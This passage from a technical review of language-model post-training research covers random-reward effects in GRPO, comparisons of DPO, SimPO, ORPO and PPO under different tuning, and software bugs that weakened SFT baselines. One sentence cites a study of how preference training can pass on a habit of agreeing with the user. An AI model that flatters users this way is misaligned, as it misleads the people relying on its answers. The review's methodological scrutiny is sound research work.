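One possible source is clipping, a rule that stops GRPO from changing the model too much in one update. Let r be the probability of a token under the model in training, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the responses. For each token, GRPO maximises

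min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where the clip function keeps r between its two limits and ε is usually 0.2. Once r rises above 1.2, the rule cancels further pushes upwards but still allows pushes downwards. Once r falls below 0.8, it cancels further pushes downwards but still allows pushes upwards. With random rewards, a token that has strayed outside the limits therefore gets pulled back.

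But *Reasoning or Memorization?* points out that this pull is lopsided for tokens that were already likely. If a token starts with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward pull at the lower limit can affect the token. Over many updates, the model should drift towards what it was already likely to write. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, that often means code or a remembered answer. The same drift would harm a model whose likely answers are wrong.

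Shao and colleagues tested this by turning off clipping in three ways. Random rewards then no longer produced a reliable gain or a rise in code use. Results were erratic across repeats with new seeds, however, and some runs did improve.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result. In repeated runs on the same model, random rewards often improved the score when clipping was off and could lower it when clipping was on. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because, with random rewards, the ordinary part changes direction at each step and largely cancels out, while a small bias in a constant direction adds up.

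Chen and colleagues propose that whether a model benefits from random rewards depends on its strength. When they used random rewards without clipping on a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have been trained on the test questions, gained less. This suggests that contamination alone isn't enough to produce the gains. It doesn't show that they can occur without contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of it in both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1.

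Their mathematical model explains less than they suggest. Suppose n of the G responses in a group are correct. The model defines the damage done by random rewards as the total advantage that correct responses lose compared with accurate rewards, before dividing by the standard deviation. This loss averages n(G − n)/G, which shrinks as a strong model gets more answers right. But n(G − n)/G is also the total advantage that correct responses get from accurate rewards. Random rewards therefore give correct responses an average advantage of exactly zero, however strong the model is. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, since random rewards take less advantage away, but it doesn't explain why their scores should rise.

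### When such results hold outside Qwen and mathematics

In *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated contamination from ability by adding tasks that were new to the models but that they could already do fairly well. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with correct and broken rewards, on mathematics problems for the mathematics tests and on logic puzzles for the logic tests.

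The study uses "model–task alignment" to mean how well a model suits a task, not whether it behaves as people want. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. By this measure, Qwen suited the mathematics tests and Llama didn't. Both suited the Operation part of the KOR-Bench benchmark, in which models apply newly introduced mathematical operations. Neither model could complete any of the Operation questions exactly from a partial prompt, so there was no sign of contamination. Both were a poor match for BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks.

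| Model and test | Score before | Gain, correct reward | Gain, random reward | Correct minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | +30.2 | +16.7 | 13.5 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | +6.1 | −5.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | +55.2 | +26.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | +15.6 | +8.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, BBH | 45.2 | +17.5 | −12.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama, BBH | 38.6 | +10.5 | −6.5 | 17.0 |

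Random rewards improved both the Qwen and Llama models on Operation, although they had harmed the Llama model on mathematics. So random rewards can improve a model without contamination, and the model doesn't have to be Qwen. Scores before training wouldn't have predicted these results. Qwen started higher on BBH than on Operation, but random rewards lowered its BBH score and raised its Operation score.

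Random rewards also raised Qwen by 8.7 points on SynLogic, even though the team had classed this set of logic puzzles as a poor match. The table has no error bars, and Oertell and colleagues' runs show how much random-reward training can vary between seeds, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. The Llama model was also instruction-tuned, while the Qwen model was a base model, so pretraining isn't the only difference between them.

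Methods that researchers had seriously proposed show the same pattern. One of these methods trains the model only on its wrong answers, by making them less likely. It brought Qwen to 68.7% on MATH-500, close to the 71.0% from standard training. On SynLogic, it left Qwen at 1.5%, while standard training raised the score from 1.5% to 42.6%, so the MATH-500 result alone doesn't show that right answers are unnecessary. Training on a single selected problem reached 65.2% on MATH-500 but 0.8% on SynLogic. Correct rewards with the full data improved both models on every test.

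Researchers haven't settled how the explanations fit together. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR rewards, attributes this to differences in the prompts, clipping and models the studies used. The explanations may be compatible, because a memorised answer and a well-practised habit are both things the model is already likely to write, and an algorithm that shifts a model towards likely outputs would strengthen either one. The explanations agree that a model can gain many points from training even when the reward taught it nothing, which matters more than the dispute to someone deciding whether to credit a method.

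### One recipe on successive checkpoints of the same model

Qwen and Llama differ in their architecture, data and training, so a comparison between them can't show which difference matters. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo et al., 2026) kept almost everything fixed by applying one recipe to checkpoints saved during the pretraining of a single model, Olmo 3 7B.

The models had to write step-by-step instructions for a practical goal, such as selling a share of a jointly owned flat. A judge compared each response with instructions from a web page and looked for any failure that would prevent the goal, such as leaving out a legally required waiting period. The score was the share of responses with no such failure. The models were trained with SFT on example instructions, then with GRPO using the judge's verdict as the main reward.

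SFT added between 3.39 and 5.36 points at every checkpoint. Reinforcement learning added 3.56 points when the model had completed 10% of its pretraining, and 20.33 points when it had completed all of it. A team that ran this recipe only on the early checkpoint would report that the two stages added about the same amount, but on the finished base model reinforcement learning added at least 3.8 times as much as SFT. The recipe was identical, so the change must come from what the model learned during the rest of pretraining. As with the Olmo 3 scores after each stage, the stages ran in sequence, so their gains can't be used to rank them as rival methods.

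Chang and colleagues also checked whether the model was remembering the web pages. They added source pages to a late phase of training between zero and ten times, then tested the model on instructions from those pages. With ten repeats, the 7B model could predict the pages almost perfectly, but its score was only 2.5 points higher than with none. The largest increase at any number of repeats was 3.3 points, much less than the almost 17 points by which the gain from reinforcement learning grew. Memorising pages therefore seems unlikely to explain most of that growth, although the check used the finished base model and not the earlier checkpoints.

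This task is closer than competition mathematics to what people ask of a chat model, though it still measures competence. The same judge supplied both the reward and the score, which is a weakness. However, when the team applied reinforcement learning to three already post-trained models, the gains persisted under two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes it less likely that the models had only learned to score well with one judge.

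### Adding a random-reward arm and a second base family

A random-reward arm is an extra training run with the same starting checkpoint, problems, algorithm and number of steps as the main run, in which coin flips replace the reward. In the notation used earlier, with c for the checkpoint, d for the data and e for the evaluation settings, the quantity of interest is

S(c, correct reward, d, e) − S(c, random reward, d, e)

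In *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains 29.1 points when trained with ground-truth rewards and 21.4 when trained with random rewards, a difference of 7.7 points. The usual comparison with the untrained model would credit the ground-truth rewards with all 29.1. That comparison is also affected by any error in the starting score, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu dispute. Comparing the two trained models avoids this problem because it doesn't use the starting score.

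In the table from *Mirage or Method?*, training with correct rewards raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 30.2 points from its starting score and Llama's by 6.1. Compared with random rewards, the advantage of correct rewards was 13.5 points for Qwen and 11.8 for Llama. Most of the apparent difference between the base models therefore came from effects of training that occurred regardless of the reward. On Operation, the advantage over random rewards still differed greatly, at 28.8 points for Qwen and 6.8 for Llama, perhaps because Llama started much higher and had less room to improve.

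Subtracting the 21.4-point gain with random rewards from the 29.1-point gain with correct rewards doesn't measure everything the model learned from correct rewards, because the two runs reached their scores in different ways. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, correct rewards first raised the share of answers with code, then lowered it as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. With random rewards, the share stayed high.

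The random-reward arm needs several seeds, because a single run can rise or fall by chance. A format-only arm also helps, because it catches gains from learning to present answers the way the marking program expects. Shao and colleagues recommend both arms as baselines. If the new method changes the algorithm but not the reward, the old and new algorithms each need a random-reward arm, since one may drift more than the other. For DPO, a similar control would swap the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the training pairs.

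A random-reward arm on one base model shows whether the reward mattered for that model, but not whether the method would help a model that behaves differently, so the design also needs at least two unrelated base families. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, adding OLMo would have exposed the broken rewards even without a random-reward arm, because they barely improved it. But a second family alone wouldn't show why the gains differ or how much of Qwen's gain came from the reward.

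The families need to have learned from unrelated sources, and their names are a poor guide to whether they did. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B learned from the same pretraining data, so agreement between them adds little evidence. The Llama model in Chen and colleagues' experiment differs from DeepSeek-R1 in name and architecture, but it had trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses and may have picked up its habits. Pretraining data are rarely public, so researchers often have to test directly for shared habits and exposure to test questions, for example by giving each model partial test questions before training begins.

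## What remains of the differences between methods on the same base model

When every method starts from the same checkpoint and is evaluated on the same test, the remaining gaps come from the methods, their data, their settings or chance. Two 2026 studies measured these gaps without promoting a new loss. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) compared eight preference methods after tuning each one separately. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants, mostly without tuning. Both conclude that new losses usually add little to DPO, but the first study is much better evidence.

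### The three losses in one notation

The DPO and SimPO losses given earlier can be written more compactly, in a form that also fits ORPO. With the same symbols as before, each method gives a response y to a prompt x a score s(y):

- DPO: s(y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), which compares the model in training with its frozen starting checkpoint
- SimPO: s(y) = (1/|y|) log π(y|x), the average log-probability per token
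- ORPO: s(y) = log[ p(y) / (1 − p(y)) ], where p(y) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|) is the typical probability of a token in the response

The losses are then:

- DPO: −log σ( β[s(y_w) − s(y_l)] )
- SimPO: −log σ( β[s(y_w) − s(y_l)] − γ )
- ORPO: −log p(y_w) − λ log σ( s(y_w) − s(y_l) )

The scaling parameter β controls how soon the gradient from a pair shrinks as the preferred response y_w becomes more likely relative to the rejected response y_l. ORPO's first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response, and λ sets the weight of the preference term.

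The same β has different effects in different losses, because DPO sums log-probabilities over a response and SimPO averages them. If training raises the log-probability of each token in a 300-token response by 0.01, DPO's score rises by 3 and SimPO's by 0.01. SimPO therefore needs a β hundreds of times larger for a comparable effect.

### Eight methods through the same two stages

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on UltraChat for three base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). For each model, they then applied every preference method to the resulting checkpoint, using the same UltraFeedback pairs. They mainly measured the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

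ORPO didn't fit this design because it combines SFT and preference learning in one stage. The team split it into an ordinary SFT stage and a second stage with only the preference term, and multiplied the scores in that term by a new parameter, β. Setting β to 1 gives the original term. They converted ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), a similar one-stage method, in the same way.

They first checked how the split affected ORPO on Llama 3.1 8B. Both stages used UltraFeedback, so the extra stage didn't add a new dataset.

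| Training | Win rate, length-corrected | Win rate, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO, original loss, from the base model | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| ORPO, original loss, after SFT | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| ORPO, preference term only, after SFT | 24.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| DPO, after SFT | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

Arena-Hard is a second set of prompts on which a judge compares responses. The original ORPO scores 8.6 points below DPO on the length-corrected win rate, but its preference term does about as well as DPO's when it also follows an SFT stage. Adding that stage wasn't enough by itself, as the second row shows, and the team also had to drop the SFT term from the loss. For someone who wants to train in a single stage, which was ORPO's selling point, 14.8 is still the relevant score.

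For the main comparison, the team searched over at least six values of β for each method and, in most cases, four learning rates. The searches weren't quite equal. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO got seven values of β and one learning rate, while DPO got six values and three learning rates. On Mistral, ORPO got eleven values of β and DPO got six. Tuning β mattered a good deal, adding 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT on the 8B model.

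The table shows the length-corrected win rate of each method's best configuration and the average across its three best configurations. IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared loss. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO use DPO's score in other formulas.

| Method | 3B, best | 3B, mean of top three | 8B, best | 8B, mean of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.4 | 11.2 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
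| SimPO | 10.6 | 10.2 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 10.0 | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 9.8 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 10.2 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 9.9 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

The 8B model scored 10.3% after SFT alone, so DPO added about 16.5 points. Replacing DPO with ORPO, the highest scorer, would add another 1.4 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8. ORPO's lead also depends on a single good configuration. It falls behind DPO, IPO and SimPO when each method's top three configurations are averaged.

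Other methods did best on other tests and models. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led on the 8B model with 21.5% against 19.0% for DPO, though the confidence intervals overlap. On Mistral, IPO had the best length-corrected win rate and SimPO the best Arena-Hard score. These results give no strong reason to prefer any of these four methods over the others.

Comparing these results across base models would be misleading. ORPO on the 8B model scored 16.8 points more than DPO on the 3B model. But when both methods used the same base model, ORPO was 0.8 points behind DPO on 3B and 1.4 points ahead on 8B, so nearly all of the 16.8 points would come from the base model.

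The amount of SFT changed the ranking too. With 5% to 10% of UltraChat, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. With less data, DPO and IPO did best, and at 3%, ASFT scored higher than both ORPO and SimPO, although it was the weakest method on the 8B model with full data. A ranking from one checkpoint may therefore not hold for another checkpoint made from the same base model.

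The team picked each method's best configuration by its AlpacaEval 2 score and then reported that score, which favours methods that were tried in more configurations. They also report no repeat training runs for the instruction-following tests. The averages over three configurations partly make up for both weaknesses, because they show that the larger gaps don't come from one lucky run.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

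The largest gap in the 8B results separates two groups of methods. In DPO, IPO, SimPO and the converted ORPO, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues call these losses pairwise. The other four are pointwise, which means that they treat each response separately. ASFT, for example, minimises

−log σ( β s(y_w) ) − log σ( −β s(y_l) )

Adding 1 to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but changes this one.

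On the 8B model, the pairwise methods averaged 27.7% and the pointwise ones 22.6%, a gap of 5.1 points. Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both this model and Mistral.

The team used a permutation test to check whether such a split could be an accident. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. The test computes the difference in average score for each division and finds the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one. The smallest possible share is 1/70, or p = 0.014. On the 8B model, all four measures (both AlpacaEval 2 win rates, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench) reached this minimum.

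On the 3B model, the raw win rate and Arena-Hard again gave p = 0.014, with gaps of about 1.5 points. But the length-corrected win rate gave p = 0.057 with a gap of 0.5, and MT-Bench showed no difference.

The four results on the 8B model all come from the same eight trained models, so they don't independently confirm one another. The test also doesn't account for chance variation in training. Mistral provides better support because it is a different base model with its own training runs.

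The eight methods differ in more than whether they are pairwise or pointwise, so the team ran a more controlled test on Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. They used two further scoring formulas from recent papers, each in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. The pairwise version had the higher average over six mathematics benchmarks in all four combinations of formula and model, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. This supports the distinction for mathematics, but doesn't show whether pairwise losses also make models more honest or safer.

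Their explanation is that some prompts give both responses high scores and others give both low ones. A pointwise loss pushes the model to change these overall levels, which uses capacity that could go towards telling good responses from bad ones. In a toy experiment with tiny networks, all the losses did equally well when the data had no such differences between prompts. With these differences added, pairwise losses did better in mid-sized networks, and the gap disappeared in larger ones.

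This fits the results on an easier task, summarising Reddit posts with the 3B model, where seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons with reference summaries. But the team didn't measure difficulty separately from the results, so the explanation still needs testing on tasks whose difficulty is known in advance.

### Twenty losses with little tuning

Li built oxRL, a framework for running many training algorithms with the same code, and used it for about 240 training runs. All the runs started from Qwen2.5 Instruct models, which had already been post-trained, and most used GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The largest experiment trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 of its variants, with five runs for each method.

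Nineteen tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 62% of the time if the tests were independent and no variant really differed from DPO. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing the 5% by the number of tests and counting a difference as significant only if p was below 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

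This is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds. ORPO scored 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, with p = 0.013, and missed only the corrected threshold. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much spread and such a strict threshold, five runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 7 points or more, not 1 point as Li writes. The experiment therefore can't support Li's estimate that the choice of loss is worth about 1 point.

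A software bug also affects how much we can learn from the repeated runs. PyTorch's data shuffler uses a seed of 0 unless given another, and oxRL didn't provide one, so runs with supposedly different training seeds used the data in the same order. DPO on the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. Li found and fixed the bug, then reran five methods at that size. DPO's three new scores were between 48.2% and 49.6%, all below the original. SimPO's new scores were also all below its original score.

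For 12 of the 20 losses in the large experiment, all five runs ended with an identical loss value, which Li attributes to the same bug. Yet every method's accuracy varied between runs, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Identical models should give almost identical answers when decoding has no randomness, so it's unclear what that variation measures, or whether the significance tests used five independent runs.

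### SimPO's move from last to first

Li found that rankings reverse with model size. Among the five methods that learn from fixed data, SimPO came last at 1.5B and first at 7B. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. Strict matching requires the answer in a set format, while flexible matching looks for a number elsewhere in the response. KTO is a preference method that needs only a good or bad label for each response.

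| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under flexible matching, SimPO falls from first to fourth at 7B, and DPO leads. Flexible matching has its own errors, for instance when a model gives the right answer and then writes another number, so this result doesn't prove that DPO is better. But the ranking depends too much on the matching rule for model size alone to explain it. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal. The 7B scores also predate the bug fix, so each is in effect a single run, and SimPO leads DPO by only 2 points under strict matching.

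The results at 3B are even harder to interpret. Before training, that model scored 10.7% under strict matching and 62.9% under flexible matching, so most of its apparent failures were formatting errors. In the original runs, SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible one to 44.3%, so whether it seems to help or harm depends on the matching rule. Li attributes DPO's rise of 68 points from 3B to 7B to scale, but much of it probably comes from the larger model writing its answers in the expected format.

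The training procedure also changed with size. The 7B runs used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, while the main runs on smaller models updated all the weights. Li trained the 3B model both ways to rule this out as a cause and found little difference. But SFT scored exactly 18.04% and SimPO 6.90% in both the original full-weight runs and the LoRA runs. Models trained in two different ways would rarely get the same number of 1,319 questions right, let alone for two methods, so this check needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

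SimPO's settings may explain much of its poor start. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while other papers usually search values of β from 2 to 10. SimPO's margin, measured in average log-probability per token, is γ/β. Its designers recommend a ratio of about 0.5, which requires tokens in the preferred response to be typically 1.6 times as likely as those in the rejected one. Li's ratio is 5, which requires them to be about 148 times as likely. Almost no pair can meet that target, so training keeps adjusting the model on pairs it already ranks correctly.

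Starting from Instruct models limits the conclusions further, because these models have already learned much of what the methods teach. They also all come from one family. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma, et al., 2025) tested DPO and its variants from several kinds of checkpoint and found that starting from an instruction-tuned model improved truthfulness. Results from an Instruct model may not carry over to training that begins with a base model.

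### Identical settings and equally tuned settings

Li gave all the methods in the main comparison a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and all the preference methods β = 0.1. This sounds fair, but it answers a narrow question, which is what happens if someone swaps one loss for another and changes nothing else. Write h for the training settings and h₀ for the shared values. The comparison then measures

S(c, M, h₀, d, e) − S(c, N, h₀, d, e)

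Most readers want to know which method is better once someone has set each one up properly. That is a different quantity:

max over h of S(c, M, h, d, e) − max over h of S(c, N, h, d, e)

The two can differ because the same settings don't suit every method. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues got the best results with β at 0.003 for DPO, 0.5 for ORPO and 1.0 for SimPO. For mathematics on Qwen2.5-7B, which is closely related to the model Li used, their best values were 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO. Li's shared value of 0.1 therefore matches their best value for DPO but is 1/200 of their best value for SimPO.

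In those tuned mathematics runs, SimPO trailed DPO by about 1.3 points at both 7B and 14B, compared with 11.5 points in Li's experiment on the 1.5B model. The models and training data differ, so tuning may not fully explain the smaller gap. SimPO's best β was the largest value tried, so a larger one might have helped.

A compromise that takes less work is to give each method the settings its designers recommend. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies how preference training can pass on a habit of agreeing with the user, kept most settings the same across methods and changed only those where a method had its own recommended range. It used β = 2.0 for SimPO and gave ORPO a learning rate eight times DPO's. This avoids gross mismatches, but a recommended value may suit the model the method's designers used better than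 the one under test.

Tuning every method equally takes far more compute. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days, while Li's whole study took about 235 GPU-hours on newer hardware. When some methods get a longer search than others, choosing the settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another would at least stop the longer search from inflating the final score.

### DPO against reinforcement learning

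An earlier dispute over DPO and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, also centred on tuning. By 2024, methods without a reward model often led academic benchmarks, although ChatGPT and Claude relied on reward models. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that researchers had been training PPO badly. They found that PPO improved with normalised advantages, large batches and a reference model that slowly follows the model in training. With these changes, PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to programming.

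Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, found the reverse. They compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, each starting from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already learned the task. Each algorithm had the same search budget of three values for each of three settings. A larger Gemma model judged 200 responses from each trained model against responses from the starting model.

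| Method | Win rate, summarisation | Win rate, helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. GRPO's lead over DPO on summarisation is therefore weak evidence. The paper lists IPO among the consistently best algorithms, but on the second task it did no better than the starting model. That task uses human preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness, so its results are more relevant to safety than the mathematics results. However, a single win rate can't show whether helpfulness or harmlessness improved.

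The disagreement about PPO may come from what each team tuned. Spangher and colleagues varied PPO's learning rate, its penalty for drifting from the starting model and its sampling temperature, none of which are among the three factors that Xu, Fu and colleagues found important. Their version of DPO also collected new preferences during training, which ordinary DPO doesn't do.

An equal budget didn't guarantee that the search found good settings, either. Of the 16 algorithms with published settings, 12 did best on summarisation at the lowest learning rate tried, and 13 did so on helpfulness and harmlessness, so many of them might have improved with an even lower rate. The study didn't include SimPO or ORPO.

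Gaps between SFT and preference optimisation can be larger than those among preference losses, but they depend heavily on the data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback responses from weaker models. SFT on the preferred responses lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In Li's experiments on the 1.5B model, SFT beat DPO by 5 points, but SFT used correct reference solutions and DPO used pairs the model generated itself.

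Geng and colleagues also tested whether DPO's gain came from the preferences or from the extra training. They paired the 8B model's own responses with those of a 3B model. Training the 8B model to prefer its own responses raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, and training it to prefer the 3B model's responses lowered the average to 63.2. On TruthfulQA, the two versions moved the score by half a point in opposite directions, which is too little to interpret without repeat runs.

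## Baselines weakened by software errors, light tuning or unequal data

A comparison can be unfair even when every method starts from the same checkpoint. The older method may have run on faulty code, received less tuning, or used less training data, and any of these makes the new method look better than it is. In the best-measured case, errors in common training software had lowered a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline's score on mathematics problems by 5.7 points.

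### Two errors in the code behind SFT baselines

Several teams have proposed "mixed-policy" methods, which combine SFT on worked solutions with RLVR instead of running the two in sequence. LUFFY adds an expert's solution to each group of the model's own attempts, ReLIFT alternates between the two kinds of training, and SRFT applies both losses at once. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues showed that much of the reported advantage of these methods came from faulty SFT baselines.

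The larger error was in DeepSpeed, an open-source library for training large models. A batch of long solutions often doesn't fit in GPU memory, so the software splits it into K micro-batches, computes a gradient for each one, and combines them before it changes the weights:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

To save more memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, in the computer's ordinary memory. In this mode, it copied only the first gradient there, so the update used g₁/K. Limozin's repair, DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, describes the other gradients as "effectively dropped instead of being accumulated". With eight micro-batches, the model would learn from an eighth of its examples. Common optimisers rescale each gradient by its recent size, so losing examples probably harmed training more than the smaller gradient did.

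The error produced no warning. An earlier DeepSpeed patch, *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, introduced it, and a comment on that patch had already pointed out the problem. Another patch, *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, fixes a related case in which the code kept only the last gradient. Three popular training frameworks, TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, rely on DeepSpeed, so one mistake could affect many papers.

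The second error was in how OpenRLHF averaged the loss across GPUs. Suppose GPU k processes n_k response tokens with a total loss of S_k, and there are D GPUs. The correct average and the one OpenRLHF used are

correct: (S₁ + … + S_D) / (n₁ + … + n_D)

faulty: (S₁/n₁ + … + S_D/n_D) / D

If one GPU has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1 and another has 4,000 tokens with an average loss of 2, the correct average is 1.8 and the faulty one is 1.5. In the faulty average, each token on the first GPU counts four times as much as a token on the second, so shorter solutions tend to get too much weight.

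Limozin and colleagues measured both errors by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and averaging its scores on mathematics benchmarks:

| SFT code | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both errors | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, an independent framework | 53.8 |

The optimiser fix adds 5.1 points without the averaging fix and 4.9 with it, so the two fixes barely interact. The verl score is a useful check because verl's developers wrote their training code separately, and the two programs' scores now differ by no more than 0.2 points.

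These errors distorted the comparison because they were in general SFT code and not in the mixed-policy code. A new method exactly as good as SFT would have appeared 5.7 points better. The errors also spread through copying. LUFFY's SFT baseline came from OpenRLHF, and Prefix-RFT, another mixed-policy method, took its SFT baselines from LUFFY.

### The corrected pipeline and its limits

Limozin and colleagues ran correct SFT, then ordinary reinforcement learning from the resulting checkpoint. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this two-stage pipeline averaged 57.0 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best published mixed-policy method. On Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 43.7, compared with 21.5 for HPT, the best mixed-policy method on that model. SFT alone reached 33.9 on Llama, well above every mixed-policy method in the comparison.

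The Llama gap may exist because reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reward, and the Llama base model rarely produces one. LUFFY and ReLIFT never exceeded 30% of the possible reward during 500 training steps on Llama. After SFT, reinforcement learning started at about 60%.

Light tuning can weaken a baseline as much as a software error can. The SFT baseline in the SRFT paper used a learning rate one tenth of that in the other papers. When Limozin and colleagues reran that baseline, SRFT beat it by 7.6 points. With a better learning rate for SFT, the margin fell to 2.1 points, so the learning rate accounted for almost three quarters of SRFT's apparent advantage.

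The study is strong evidence that the published baselines were too weak, but weaker evidence about how the methods rank. Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one training seed each, so a low score could reflect an unlucky run rather than a poor method. They took the other competing methods' scores from the original papers, which used a different prompt template. They also couldn't confirm that the SFT baselines for ReLIFT and HPT had the errors, because neither paper gives its full SFT settings. On tests outside mathematics, SRFT still led with 62.5 against 59.9. Nobody tested whether a mixed-policy stage would help if it began from a properly trained SFT checkpoint. The experiments covered only reasoning, so they don't show how often such errors affect comparisons of safety training.

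Some papers may still have used weak baselines after the correction. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes another mixed-policy method, with the same base model and training problems. It reports 49.1 for its method and 48.2 for the older pipeline of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues got 57.0 with that pipeline on the same six mathematics benchmarks. The two teams may have tested their models differently, so the 8.8-point gap doesn't prove that the later baseline was faulty. But until someone explains the gap, a 0.9-point lead is weak evidence that the new method is better.

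In the same table, a competing method, TRAPO, scored 2.0 after training, although the untrained base model scored 19.0. Zhong and colleagues stopped that run early because training had collapsed, and they blame the method for giving the model too much expert text. This shows that one attempt to reproduce TRAPO failed, but it would count against the method only if its designers' own code and settings also failed on this model.

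Errors in a benchmark can also weaken a baseline. *Faster and Better?* (2026) examined ways of speeding up models that control robots and found that fixing the benchmarks could reverse the ranking. On one set of tasks, the fixes raised the ordinary model's success rate from 0.4% to 53.2% and moved it from last place to first.

### Equal tuning budgets

Other parts of machine learning had the same problem earlier. In 2018, Lucic and others compared variants of generative adversarial networks. With enough tuning and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original. In the same year, Henderson and others showed that public implementations of the same reinforcement learning algorithm could give very different results on simulated control tasks. Researchers could therefore make their own method look better, even unintentionally, by comparing it with a weak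 implementation of a rival.

An equal tuning budget gives each method the same number of attempts. To see why this matters, suppose two methods are equally good and their scores across settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 3 attempts would be about 1.7 points above the average, and the best of 24 would be about 3.9 points above it, so the method with 24 attempts would appear 2.2 points better. Two of the preference papers discussed earlier list 3 and 24 settings for DPO and SimPO.

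The remedy depends on what causes the spread. If the cause is chance, the lead should disappear when researchers retrain the winning configuration with new seeds and test it on prompts they didn't use to choose it. If some settings really are better, the longer search was useful, and researchers should have searched as extensively for the other method's best settings.

Tuning attempts are hard to count fairly. A new method's designers have usually tried many versions before the final experiment, and those attempts should count toward its tuning budget. DPO also has an advantage, because years of published work have already found reasonable settings for common models. In addition, 20 runs of reinforcement learning may use far more computing power than 20 runs of SFT. A paper can address these problems by reporting each method's best score after 1, 5 and 20 attempts, along with the computing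 power used per attempt.

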